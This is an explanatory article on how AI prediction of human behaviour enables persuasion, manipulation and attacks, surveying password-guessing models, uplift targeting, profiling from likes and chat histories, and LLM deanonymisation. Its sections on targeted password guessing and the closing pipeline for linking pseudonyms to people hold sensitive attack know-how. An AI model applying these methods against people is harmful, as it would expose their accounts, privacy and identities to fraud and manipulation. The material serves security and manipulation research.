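# Human predictability as an attack surface for persuasive and manipulative AI

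## What it means for human behaviour to be predictable

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to affect it. This includes the people who use the system, since an employee can hand over a password or approve a payment that no outsider could have reached alone. People are also predictable, at least in some respects. For example, they choose passwords in patterns that a model can learn, and an attacker can use the model to try the most likely passwords first. AI systems can now model much more about a person, including what the person is likely to buy, believe or reply to. Similar attacks may therefore work more widely, but that depends on whether a model that can predict people's choices can also steer them, which password guessing does not require.

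Most of the attacks at issue are social engineering, which is deceiving a person to get access, money or information. Phishing is the best-known kind. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its glossary as an attempt to acquire sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through a fraudulent email or website whose author poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person. In spear phishing, the attacker writes the message for one recipient. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, lists urgency, authority and familiarity as the human responses that phishing exploits, whereas other attacks exploit software flaws.

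### Guessing a choice that someone has already made

Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a choice is. If each option has probability p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, and a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely options has n bits. Bonneau explains in *The science of guessing* that H corresponds to the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password when each question can cover a whole set ("is it one of these million?"). But an attacker at a login page can only try one password at a time, and has a guess budget, which is the number of tries before the site locks the account or the attacker gives up.

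Two other measures fit that situation better. Min-entropy is −log₂ of the largest p, so it depends only on the most popular choice. Success within k guesses is the sum of the k largest values of p, which is the share of accounts an attacker opens by trying the k most popular passwords on each.

These measures can differ widely. If 1% of users share one password and the other 99% choose evenly among 2⁴⁰ others, the shared password contributes about 0.07 bits to the entropy and the rest contribute about 39.6. The total is about 39.7 bits, nearly that of a random 40-bit key, but the min-entropy is only 6.6 bits because a single guess opens 1% of the accounts. Nine more guesses add almost nothing, since each of the remaining passwords belongs to roughly one user in a trillion.

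Real passwords have a similar top end. With Yahoo's cooperation, Bonneau collected the passwords of 69.3 million users, in scrambled form, over 48 hours in May 2011. The most popular password was used by 1.08% of them, which gives a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that ten guesses per account open around 1% of accounts, though the figure in the data is closer to 1.8%. A few very strong passwords can make averages useless. In a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, a little over twenty users seem to have chosen 128-bit random strings, which is enough to raise the average number of guesses per password across all users to at least 2¹⁰⁶. That average doesn't matter to an attacker with millions of accounts to try, who can skip the hard ones. Someone who sends a fraudulent email to a million people is in much the same position, and can succeed even if most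 recipients are unpredictable, as long as enough of the others fall for the same approach.

### Predicting an action and changing it

A password exists before anyone guesses it, and guessing does not change it. Persuading someone with a message is harder because the message is meant to bring about an action that has not happened yet. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) takes up an old distinction from economics between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can change them. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click on it. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers may fill it.

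This gives a firm two ways to predict well. It can learn how people behave now, or it can push them towards behaviour that its model predicts better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning, which is all that password guessing uses, and the second steering. They write a model's error after launch as its error on people as they behave now, plus the change in that error caused by the launch's effect on their behaviour.

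How far people can be steered depends on their circumstances as well as on the model used to predict them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's power to steer people as the average change it could cause in their data with its most effective available action. In their theoretical model, this power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user, and it falls when users have alternatives. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none. By that standard, a platform that someone uses every day is in a stronger position than a stranger who emails them. The stranger's position is weak, however good their model of the recipient, because the recipient can ignore the email.

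What a would-be steerer needs to know is an effect, the difference between what a person does with the message and what the same person does without it. For people with characteristics x, statisticians write the average effect as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the outcome with the message and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for one person, so the way to estimate τ reliably is to run an experiment and compare similar people who did and did not get the message. An ordinary prediction of behaviour, E[Y(0) | X = x], is much cheaper. Records of what people did in the past are enough.

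Predicting what people will do and predicting how a message will change what they do can lead to opposite choices about whom to target. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses a field experiment at the City University of New York in which a random half of about 25,000 students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimates how much of this gain would have remained if the university had reminded only half of the students. Choosing them at random would have kept half of it. Choosing those predicted to be least likely to file would have kept less than a third, even though they seem to need a reminder most. Choosing those with the highest estimated effect would have kept about 68%, and choosing with a simpler model, which assumes that a reminder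 adds a constant amount to the log-odds of filing, would have kept about 75%.

The simpler model also suggests why it fails to target reminders at the students least likely to file. If a reminder adds 0.5 to the log-odds of filing, a student with a 50% chance moves to 62%, while a student with a 5% chance moves only to 8%. Text messages mostly did not change the behaviour of the students who were easiest to identify as non-filers.

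This is one experiment with one mild kind of message, and prediction sometimes does better. Reminding the students *most* likely to file would have worked well, although Athey and colleagues could only establish that from the experiment. In an advertising example from *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), a model trained only on people who had not seen the ad chose targets at least as well as a model trained to estimate the ad's effect. The same features predicted both buying and being swayed, and buying was less noisy. Noise makes effects hard to estimate because they are often tiny. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) mentions that an ad campaign might influence 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, which leaves little signal for estimating how the effect differs from person to person. So an attacker who cannot run large experiments will usually have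 to rely on predictions of behaviour and hope that they correlate with the effects.

### What personalisation can add

Even someone who knew every effect exactly might gain little by writing to each person differently. The value of personalisation is the average response when each person gets their own best message, minus the average response when everybody gets the single message that does best overall:

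V = E[maxₘ r(x, m)] − maxₘ E[r(x, m)],

where r(x, m) is the rate at which people with characteristics x respond to message m. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, build their test on essentially this quantity.

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. They are arithmetic and say nothing about how real people respond. Take two groups of equal size and two messages:

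| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 5% |
| Group B | 4% | 9% |

Sending either message to everybody gets a 7% response rate. If the sender knows each person's group and sends message 1 to group A and message 2 to group B, the response rate is 9.5%, so V is 2.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the sender has to infer each person's group and is right 60% of the time. Group A then responds at 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%, and group B at 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 4% = 7%. The average is 7.5%, which achieves a fifth of the possible gain. At 50% accuracy there is no gain, and below that the sender would do better to send everyone the same message.

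In another case, 20% of group A responds to message 1 and 5% to message 2, compared with 4% and 2% of group B. The groups are now very different. Even if a model predicted each person's response to both messages perfectly, V would still be zero, because message 1 is best for everyone and gets a 12% response rate with or without the model. A sender who wrongly believed that group B preferred message 2 would get 11%.

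In this last case, the model is still useful for choosing whom to contact. If the sender can reach only half of the people, writing only to group A raises the response rate from 12% to 20%. That increase matters a lot to a scammer who has to spend an hour on the phone with each target, but much less to someone sending email, where adding a recipient takes almost no extra time or money.

Li and Brunskill point out that personalisation can help only if different people have different best options, which requires more than differences in how they respond. They also warn that finding the best option for each subgroup takes far more data than finding the best one overall, so a personalised rule learned from limited data can do worse than a single choice for everyone.

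Their results on real data are mixed. In a trial of drug treatment and psychotherapy for chronic depression, with 647 patients, they found no significant gain from tailoring the treatment. In 247 online courses with almost 200,000 participants, where researchers had tried several psychological interventions to get more students to finish, the estimated gain in completion from tailoring was 0.18% ± 0.26%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tailoring joke recommendations produced a small but clear gain of 0.134 points out of 5. This may be because the joke data included each person's ratings of 90 other jokes, while the other two datasets had nothing similar, though three datasets are too few to be sure.

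The same calculation works for passwords. With 1,000 guesses, Bonneau's list of the most popular passwords among women opened 7.8% of women's accounts and 6.3% of men's. The men's list opened 6.8% of women's accounts and 7.1% of men's. For equal numbers of men and women, matching the list to the user's sex would open 7.45% of accounts, while using the women's list for everyone would open 7.05%. Bonneau thought real attackers were unlikely to bother matching lists to users. An attacker who knows a user's birthday or an old password can do much better than one who knows only the user's sex.

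All of this assumes a fixed set of messages. A language model can write a new one for each person, and Li and Brunskill leave that case to future work, giving the example of AI-generated individual ads. The formula still applies in principle, but nobody can list the options in advance or test each one on thousands of people.

### Persuasion, manipulation and how researchers measure them

A message can change what someone does fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person is free to examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.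 Deception is a special case of manipulation, so phishing counts as manipulation.

The reminders to the New York students are a less clear case. They were about a real deadline and real money, but their designers also wrote them to trigger loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging, which alters the setting in which people choose, from manipulation. A truthful message that relies on a bias could arguably count as either.

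On their definition, a failed attempt at manipulation still counts as manipulation. They call the wrong in the attempt itself "process harm" and the damage from a changed belief or action "outcome harm". Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely. The distinction between process and outcome matters when interpreting experiments, because most of them record whether people changed but not how. A good argument can also produce a large change. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues in the model's replies separately.

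The standard outcome measure in phishing studies is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test message. People cannot click a link they never received, so the click rate measures the message's effect without a control group that receives no message. It covers only the first step, since someone who clicks may still refuse to enter a password.

Measuring a message's effect on attitudes does require a control group, because people hold attitudes before they see the message. Researchers ask people to rate their attitude on a scale, subtract the control group's average from the average among those who saw the message, and report the difference in percentage points. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) does this and also compares tailored messages with the best untailored one, as V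 requires. Studies that use other scales can convert their results to percentage points. For example, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 of a unit on its scale, or 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

An average shift of five points on a 0–100 scale may mean that everybody moved five points, or that one person in twenty moved from one end of the scale to the other. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count the people who crossed the midpoint, and also those who then agreed to sign a petition or give up part of their pay. They report odds ratios relative to participants who read static cards instead of talking to a model. An odds ratio of 2 means a rise from 10% of people to about 18%, or from 50% to about 67%.

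## How password models learn what people choose

The simplest password guesser counts how often each password occurs in a leak and tries the most common first, as in Bonneau's lists. Counting works well for the most popular passwords, but many people have a password that nobody else in the leak chose. To guess those, a program has to estimate the probability of passwords it has never seen.

Cracking programs such as Hashcat guess passwords using rules that capitalise a dictionary word, swap its letters for digits or join it to another word. Rules are fast, but people have to write them, and it is hard to know which to apply first. Probabilistic models learn the order from leaked passwords.

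### Counting letters and counting parts

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2005), in *Fast Dictionary Attacks on Passwords Using Time-Space Tradeoff*, started from the observation that the letters in easily remembered passwords probably follow much the same distribution as the letters in the user's native language. The probability of a password with characters c₁ to cₙ is

P(c₁…cₙ) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | c₁…cₙ₋₁),

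where each factor is the probability of a character given those before it. A Markov model simplifies this by looking back only one character, or a few, so that a program can estimate every factor by counting.

Suppose a leak contains three passwords, "sam1", "sam1" and "pat2", and the model predicts each character from the one before it. Two of the three passwords start with s. The letter after s is always a, the letter after a is m in two cases out of three, and the character after m is always 1. The probability of "sam1" is 2/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9, or 44%. Nobody chose "sat2", but the model gives it a probability of 22% because it combines the start of "sam1" with the end of "pat2".

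*Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Weir and colleagues, 2009) introduced the grammar model, which counts larger parts. It splits each password into runs of letters, digits and symbols, then multiplies the probability of the structure by the probability of each part. All three passwords in the example have the structure "three letters, one digit", so "sam1" gets 1 × 2/3 × 2/3, which is 44% again. If the leak had also contained one password made only of digits, the first factor would be 3/4 instead of 1.

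| Probability | Markov model | Grammar model |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | sam1 | sam1 |
| 22% each | sat2, pam1 | sam2, pat1 |
| 11% | pat2 | pat2 |

Both models rank two passwords that nobody used above "pat2", which somebody did. This is probably a mistake with a leak of three passwords, but with a leak of millions it is how a model finds passwords that are not in the leak. The Markov model makes new words out of letter sequences from the leak, while the grammar keeps words whole and attaches different digits to them. The grammar also treats the word and the digits as independent, so it would not capture that "182" is much more likely after "blink" than after most other words.

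Neither model could guess "tom3", since some of its parts never occur in the leak. The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves a little probability for combinations missing from the training data. One version, called backoff, predicts the next character from the last several characters if that sequence is common enough in the leak, and from fewer characters if it isn't.

The model still has to produce a list of guesses, but a standard keyboard allows about six quadrillion eight-character passwords, far too many to score and sort. Programs therefore build guesses from left to right and drop unlikely beginnings early, which produces a list close to the true ranking with a small fraction of the computation.

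### Neural networks and language models

Neural password models use the same formula but get the probabilities from a network instead of from counts. The network takes in all the characters so far and outputs a probability for each possible next character. Training adjusts the same weights for every password in the leak, so a pattern learned from one word can carry over to similar words.

PassGAN, from 2019, generated realistic passwords but not their probabilities, so it could not rank its guesses by likelihood. PassGPT, from 2023, went back to predicting one character at a time. It used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but learned only from leaked passwords. It guessed roughly 20% more unseen passwords than PassGAN.

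Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) examined whether a password model guesses better if it has first learned ordinary language. In *PassGPT+*, they took GPT-2, which had already learned from web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million passwords from the RockYou leak. They tested it on 2.4 million other RockYou passwords, none of them in the training set. With 100 million guesses, the model found 22.53% of them, compared with 19.37% for PassGPT. With 100,000 guesses, it found only 0.085%, slightly fewer than Hashcat's hand-written rules.

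That second figure is so low because Anand and colleagues removed every password the model had already seen, including the popular ones that make an attacker's first guesses so effective. Their test therefore measures only how well a model guesses new passwords, and the figure can't be compared directly with Bonneau's result that ten guesses open more than 1% of accounts.

The gain from learning ordinary language may also be smaller than it looks, because the new model is larger than PassGPT and went through the training passwords three times instead of once. Anand and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Their most interesting result may be that the model also worked on newer passwords. RockYou's passwords date from 2009, but without retraining, the model found 17.72% of a sample from a 2020 leak that shared no passwords with RockYou. This is 79% of its success rate on RockYou,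 so the habits it learned were evidently not specific to one site or year.

More recently, Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, presented PassLLM, a method for fine-tuning larger models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen on leaked passwords. It uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On 11 real password datasets, PassLLM's success rates in population-wide guessing were generally 2.87% to 17.07% higher than those of the best competing method. If those gains are relative, as they seem to be, PassLLM would guess 20.6% to 23.4% of passwords where the competing method guesses 20%, which is a modest improvement.

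Such rankings need some caution. Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) argue in *MAYA* that inconsistent testing has prevented meaningful comparisons between neural password guessers, and they re-implemented six to test them on equal terms.

### Adding facts about the person

A population-wide guesser tries the same list of passwords on everyone. Targeted guessing replaces P(password) with P(password | facts about this person), so the list differs for each target.

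To train a targeted model, researchers match leaks that contain both passwords and personal data. The input is a person's name, username, email address and birthday, and the output is the password they chose. From many pairs, the model can learn, for example, how often people put their first name before their year of birth or use the last part of their email address. It can then apply these patterns to someone whose name was not in the training data by filling in that person's details. It does not need to learn how this person's habits differ from other people's.

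PassLLM gained more here than in population-wide guessing. With personal data, it guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of common users within 100 tries, depending on the dataset, and outperformed its best rival by 15.10% to 45.98%. These gains must be relative, since 45.98 percentage points would exceed the highest success rate. In Bonneau's data, a list of popular passwords opened about 7% of accounts with ten times as many guesses. The comparison is rough because the users and sites were different, but the gap is large.

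*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that language models will autonomously gather information about a victim, for instance from social media, as well as turn it into guesses. In the password experiments, the researchers already had the information in a leaked file.

### Why an old password is so informative

An old password is a sample of the behaviour that an attacker wants to predict, whereas a name or birthday may have nothing to do with someone's password. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang (2026) cite research in which 20% to 59% of users reused an existing password exactly and 21% to 33% modified one slightly. The average user has 80 to 107 online accounts, which makes reuse hard to avoid without help.

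When someone's old password has leaked, the obvious first guess is that same password. Li and Wang matched people across leaks by email address, and in twelve of their thirteen test sets, between 16% and 34% of people had the same password in both leaks. In the other set, 5% did. By comparison, guessing the most popular password in Bonneau's Yahoo data would have opened 1.08% of accounts.

If the person changed the password, the model has to guess how. The formula is the same as before except that every factor now depends on the old password A as well:

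P(B | A) = P(b₁ | A) × P(b₂ | A, b₁) × … × P(bₙ | A, b₁…bₙ₋₁).

*PointerGuess* (Xiu and Wang, 2024) models the choice between keeping and changing parts of an old password. For each character of the new password, the model estimates one distribution for copying a character from the old password and another for producing a new one, then combines the two. This lets it move a whole word, whereas earlier models had to delete and insert characters one by one.

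Li and Wang add a lookup of other people's password changes. They store the model's internal representation of each step in millions of known changes. When the model guesses a new password, it retrieves the 32 stored steps most similar to the current one and shifts its prediction towards the characters that followed them. This is meant to catch changes that keep an idea but few of the characters, such as "Shark0301" becoming "Bear11".

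The table shows the share of accounts that their model opened when given one old password. The security-savvy group consists mainly of users of a web-hosting service, many of whom administer websites.

| | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common users, all | 43.0% | 47.1% | 50.7% |
| Common users with a different new password | 19.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% |
| Security-savvy users, all | 23.0% | 26.6% | 31.2% |
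| Security-savvy users with a different new password | 5.9% | 10.3% | 15.9% |

For common users, the first guess is the unchanged old password, which needs no model. That guess accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 47% success rate within 100 guesses, and the other 99 guesses add about 18. Few of the changes that the model guessed correctly were subtle. Of roughly 35,000 passwords in Li and Wang's breakdown, 6,370 were popular passwords and only 636 involved a change like "Shark" to "Bear". Most of the rest were presumably small edits.

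Better models also tend to succeed with the same people. Li and Wang compared their model with PointerGuess and another strong rival, and 58% of the passwords guessed by at least one model were guessed by all three. Differences between models can be smaller than differences between tests. Within 100 guesses, PointerGuess found 25.21% of common users' changed passwords in Xiu and Wang's experiments but 22.12% in Li and Wang's.

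More information about the person seems to help more reliably than a cleverer model. Xiu and Wang raised their success rate within 100 guesses by a relative 31% by using several old passwords instead of one. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined old passwords with personal facts and population-wide habits in *MDIGuess*, which guessed 35.14% of passwords within 1,000 tries on average across eight attack scenarios. That was 43.64% better than the average for four earlier targeted guessers. In the scenarios they analysed further, adding a list of popular passwords and pre-training on general leaks improved results by only 0.87% to 1.39%.

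### What part of a password gives away

Sometimes an attacker learns part of the password, perhaps by watching someone type or by looking at smudges on a keypad. *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) measured how much this helps. For an attacker with ten guesses and some personal facts about the target, knowing the length of the password raised the success rate by 47% to 82% in relative terms. Knowing the length and one character roughly doubled it, to between 7% and 29% depending on the dataset. With an old password in place of the personal facts, the success rate reached 33% to 73%.

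One character can do this because the attacker already has a ranked list of guesses. The character rules out every guess that does not fit, including many near the top, and the rest move up. Some passwords that would have been thirtieth or fiftieth are now among the first ten. Knowing the first character gives a success rate 6% to 14% higher than knowing one from a random position.

In one experiment, knowing which digits a four-digit PIN contained, but not their order, raised the success rate within ten guesses from 14% to 35%. Most of that gain must come from having fewer PINs to try. Four different digits have only 24 possible orders, so ten random guesses would cover 42% of them. The 35% may therefore understate the danger of a worn keypad, which reveals the digits in use.

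In the same work, Zou and colleagues compared old and new methods by hiding about half of the characters in a password and having each model fill the gaps. For common patterns, where the leak contains enough examples to count, a smoothed counting model found 84% of the matching passwords with a million guesses, while the best of the earlier neural models found 66%. The counting model took under six minutes to train. Their own neural network took more than 84 hours and beat the counting model only on the rarest patterns, where it found 49% against 43%.

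### Why fluency is not enough

All of these guessers learned from real passwords. *When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models without that training: TinyLlama, Falcon-RW-1B and Flan-T5-Small. Each model got a profile with details such as a name, birthdate and hobbies, and had to produce ten likely passwords. The best model was right 1.34% of the time, even though the scoring ignored capital letters and symbols. Simple hand-written rules reached 33.07% according to the paper's discussion, but 21.9% according to its results table.

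This test has a serious weakness as evidence that a model needs to see real passwords. Faker, a program that invents personal details, generated the 20,000 profiles, and the paper does not explain where the "correct" passwords came from. If a script built them from names and years, rules that combine names and years would do well. The experiment would then measure how closely each method matched the script, not how well it predicted the passwords people choose.

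The three models tested in 2025 were also tiny, and the researchers used one standard instruction for all of them. The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of a small version of PassLLM from 2.02% to 8.48% by changing only its instruction. The poor 2025 result is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier model could do now.

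The RockYou experiments provide better evidence for the value of training on real passwords. PassGPT had not been trained on ordinary text and still found 19.37% of the unseen passwords. A larger model that had already been trained on web text, and was trained for longer, found about three percentage points more. Ordinary text may well be enough for a model to learn that people use birthdays in their passwords. Ranking guesses also requires information about how often they do so, and whether they more often write the full date or only the year. That information is scarce in ordinary text, but a leak contains millions of examples.

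General models also have password habits of their own, which differ from people's. In one test for *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave the same 16-character string 18 times. Standard strength calculators rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits, but anyone who guessed that string first would have been right 36% of the time. Anyone can study these habits without leaked passwords by asking the model for more examples.

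### Five conditions for successful guessing

Password guessing works as well as it does because five conditions hold together:

1. There is a large record of real choices. The datasets that Li and Wang used contain 4.8 billion passwords. People chose them to protect actual accounts, so the record shows what they do and not what they tell a researcher they would do.

2. The target is exact. One wrong character makes a guess worthless, which is demanding but leaves no doubt about what a model should be optimising. Anand and colleagues also built a guesser that uses diffusion, a technique behind many image generators. With ten million guesses it found 0.03% of the test passwords, against 5.66% for their language model. They suggest that small errors build up as it fills in the characters, and a nearly correct password has no value.

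3. The attacker gets many cheap tries. Someone who has stolen a site's scrambled passwords can test guesses on their own computer, and the fastest model in the comparison by Zou, Wang and Duan generates almost 300,000 guesses a second. At a login page the budget is much smaller. Li and Wang cite limits from 100 tries a month, which NIST recommends, to 1,440 a day on some of the largest sites. An attacker with few tries needs better information, such as an old password.

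4. Success gives a clear signal. The account opens, or the scrambled guess matches the stolen record. The attacker learns this immediately, from a single case, without having to compare it with what would have happened otherwise.

5. The target stays fixed during the attack. A wrong guess does not make the password any harder to guess, and the owner usually has no idea that anyone is trying. Even if the thousandth guess is the right one, the 999 failures before it have cost the attacker only time.

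## Building a profile of a person from public traces

The password experiments used personal facts from leaked files, but someone who wants to deceive or persuade a particular person usually has to collect such facts from what that person has left online. The result is a profile, a summary of facts and inferred traits about one person.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts the contents of a profile by how hard they are to find. Some are stated outright, such as an email address on a staff page. Others have to be inferred from a single text, and the rest can be found only by combining several sources. In one example, a student posts an acceptance email from a security conference with the name hidden and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the site shows which city the post came from. That city has only one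 university, so a reader can find the student's name in the conference's public list of accepted papers, which gives authors' affiliations.

Profiling a person from public traces used to take an investigator's time. Chen and colleagues built a language model agent that starts with little more than a name and an affiliation, searches the web, and decides what to look up next. It produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for less than $3 each. But the targets were scholars, who tend to have more public information than most people, and an accurate profile can still leave out most of a person's life.

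### Traits from Facebook likes

Profiling from online behaviour is older than language models. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied 58,466 US volunteers who had used a Facebook app that offered personality tests. They recorded which of 55,814 things, such as bands and brands, each volunteer had "liked". They compressed these records into 100 scores per person, based on which likes tend to go together, and used regression to predict each trait from the scores. They tested the predictions only on people whose data they had not used to fit the regression.

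Given one person from each of two groups, the model could tell which was which for 95% of pairs of African American and white users, 93% of pairs of men and women, 88% of pairs of gay and heterosexual men, and 85% of pairs of Democrats and Republicans.

These figures don't measure how often a guess about one person would be right. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, a cut-off that flags half of the gay men also flags about 5% of the heterosexual men, who are far more numerous. About two thirds of the flagged men would be heterosexual. The flag would be poor evidence about any one man, but the share of gay men would be about seven times higher in the flagged group than in the whole sample, which could be enough for someone who targets people in bulk.

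Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and no higher than 0.30 for the other three "Big Five" personality traits. The openness predictions accounted for 18% of the variation between people. Part of the error comes from the questionnaire, since the openness scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50.

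The likes that revealed a trait often had no obvious connection to it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Avoiding obviously revealing pages therefore offers little protection.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou et al., 2015) compared a model of this kind with people's friends, using 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire. The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, against 0.49 for the friends' judgements. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed ten likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227. These comparisons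 measure agreement with how people describe themselves, so a spouse may still know much better what would persuade someone to make an unwise payment.

### Age, place and income from anonymous posts

Kosinski's method needs data from thousands of people whose traits are already known. A language model can guess traits without such data, because it has learned from ordinary text what people in different places and circumstances write about. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

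For their main test, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They read the comments themselves and labelled eight attributes wherever they could. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and scored the answers against the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% correct, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelling.

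| Attribute | Usable labels, out of 520 profiles | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The middle column matters as much as the last one because the test covers only about a quarter of the 4,160 labels in a complete set of profiles (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For income, GPT-4 was right about 25 of the 520 people. It may have been right about others, but nobody could check. The 85.5% therefore measures accuracy on attributes that a careful human reader could also find.

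Even after a commercial tool had deleted place names, ages, organisations and similar details, GPT-4 got 55% of locations right.

### What chatbot histories and memories add

People tell chatbots things that they would not post in public. These chat histories are not public traces in the usual sense, but companies share them with researchers, release some as datasets and prepare them for advertising (Zaman and Garimella, 2026, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*). Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood.

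They then removed the messages in which people explicitly stated things like their age or gender. From the remaining messages, they asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to guess the age group, gender and country of 1,057 users. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
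|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was hardly better than the conventional one at guessing age. It succeeded at guessing countries, but the language people write in is a clue, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. The model may also have seen the names of people's home towns. The paper's introduction mentions removing named entities such as places, but its methods section describes using that step only to audit what people had disclosed.

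Zaman and Garimella compared several kinds of record for 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT histories were the best source for age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that even the adverts a platform shows someone can reveal private attributes. This is possible because the platform has already chosen the adverts to fit that person.

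Inferring personality from text still works poorly. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews with US adults about recent experiences. The models' personality ratings never correlated above 0.27 with the participants' own questionnaire answers. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) trained a smaller model on the ChatGPT histories of 668 people to sort them into three levels of each trait. The model beat the baseline in only some cases. The best example in the abstract is a 44% relative improvement for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were one in three, the model would be right 48% of the time.

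The two studies disagree on which traits are easiest to predict. Zhu and colleagues' models predicted conscientiousness best, but *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Cögendez's model struggled with it. A chatbot that can ask questions has an advantage over one that only reads. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot instructed to draw out people's personalities reached an average correlation of 0.44, about the same as Kosinski's best result from likes.

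Some chatbots also write profiles of their users as a normal feature. ChatGPT's memory keeps notes from past conversations to use in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes, donated by 80 users. Only 4% followed a recognisable request to remember something, and ChatGPT saved the rest automatically. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% described something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear. One note recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o classified the notes, and its agreement with human annotators on personal data averaged 74%.

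Most of the notes (84%) were based directly on what the user had told ChatGPT. Anyone who broke into such an account would find a ready-made profile that relies much less on guesswork than one built from likes or posts.

### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Many people post their most revealing comments under a pseudonym. A profile built from those comments is much more useful to an attacker who can connect it to a name and contact details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether language models can make this connection.

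The method begins with a model that summarises the identifying details in each account's posts. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A search uses these lists to find the closest candidates, and a stronger model reads this shortlist and either picks a match or declines to. Each match gets a confidence score, so the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

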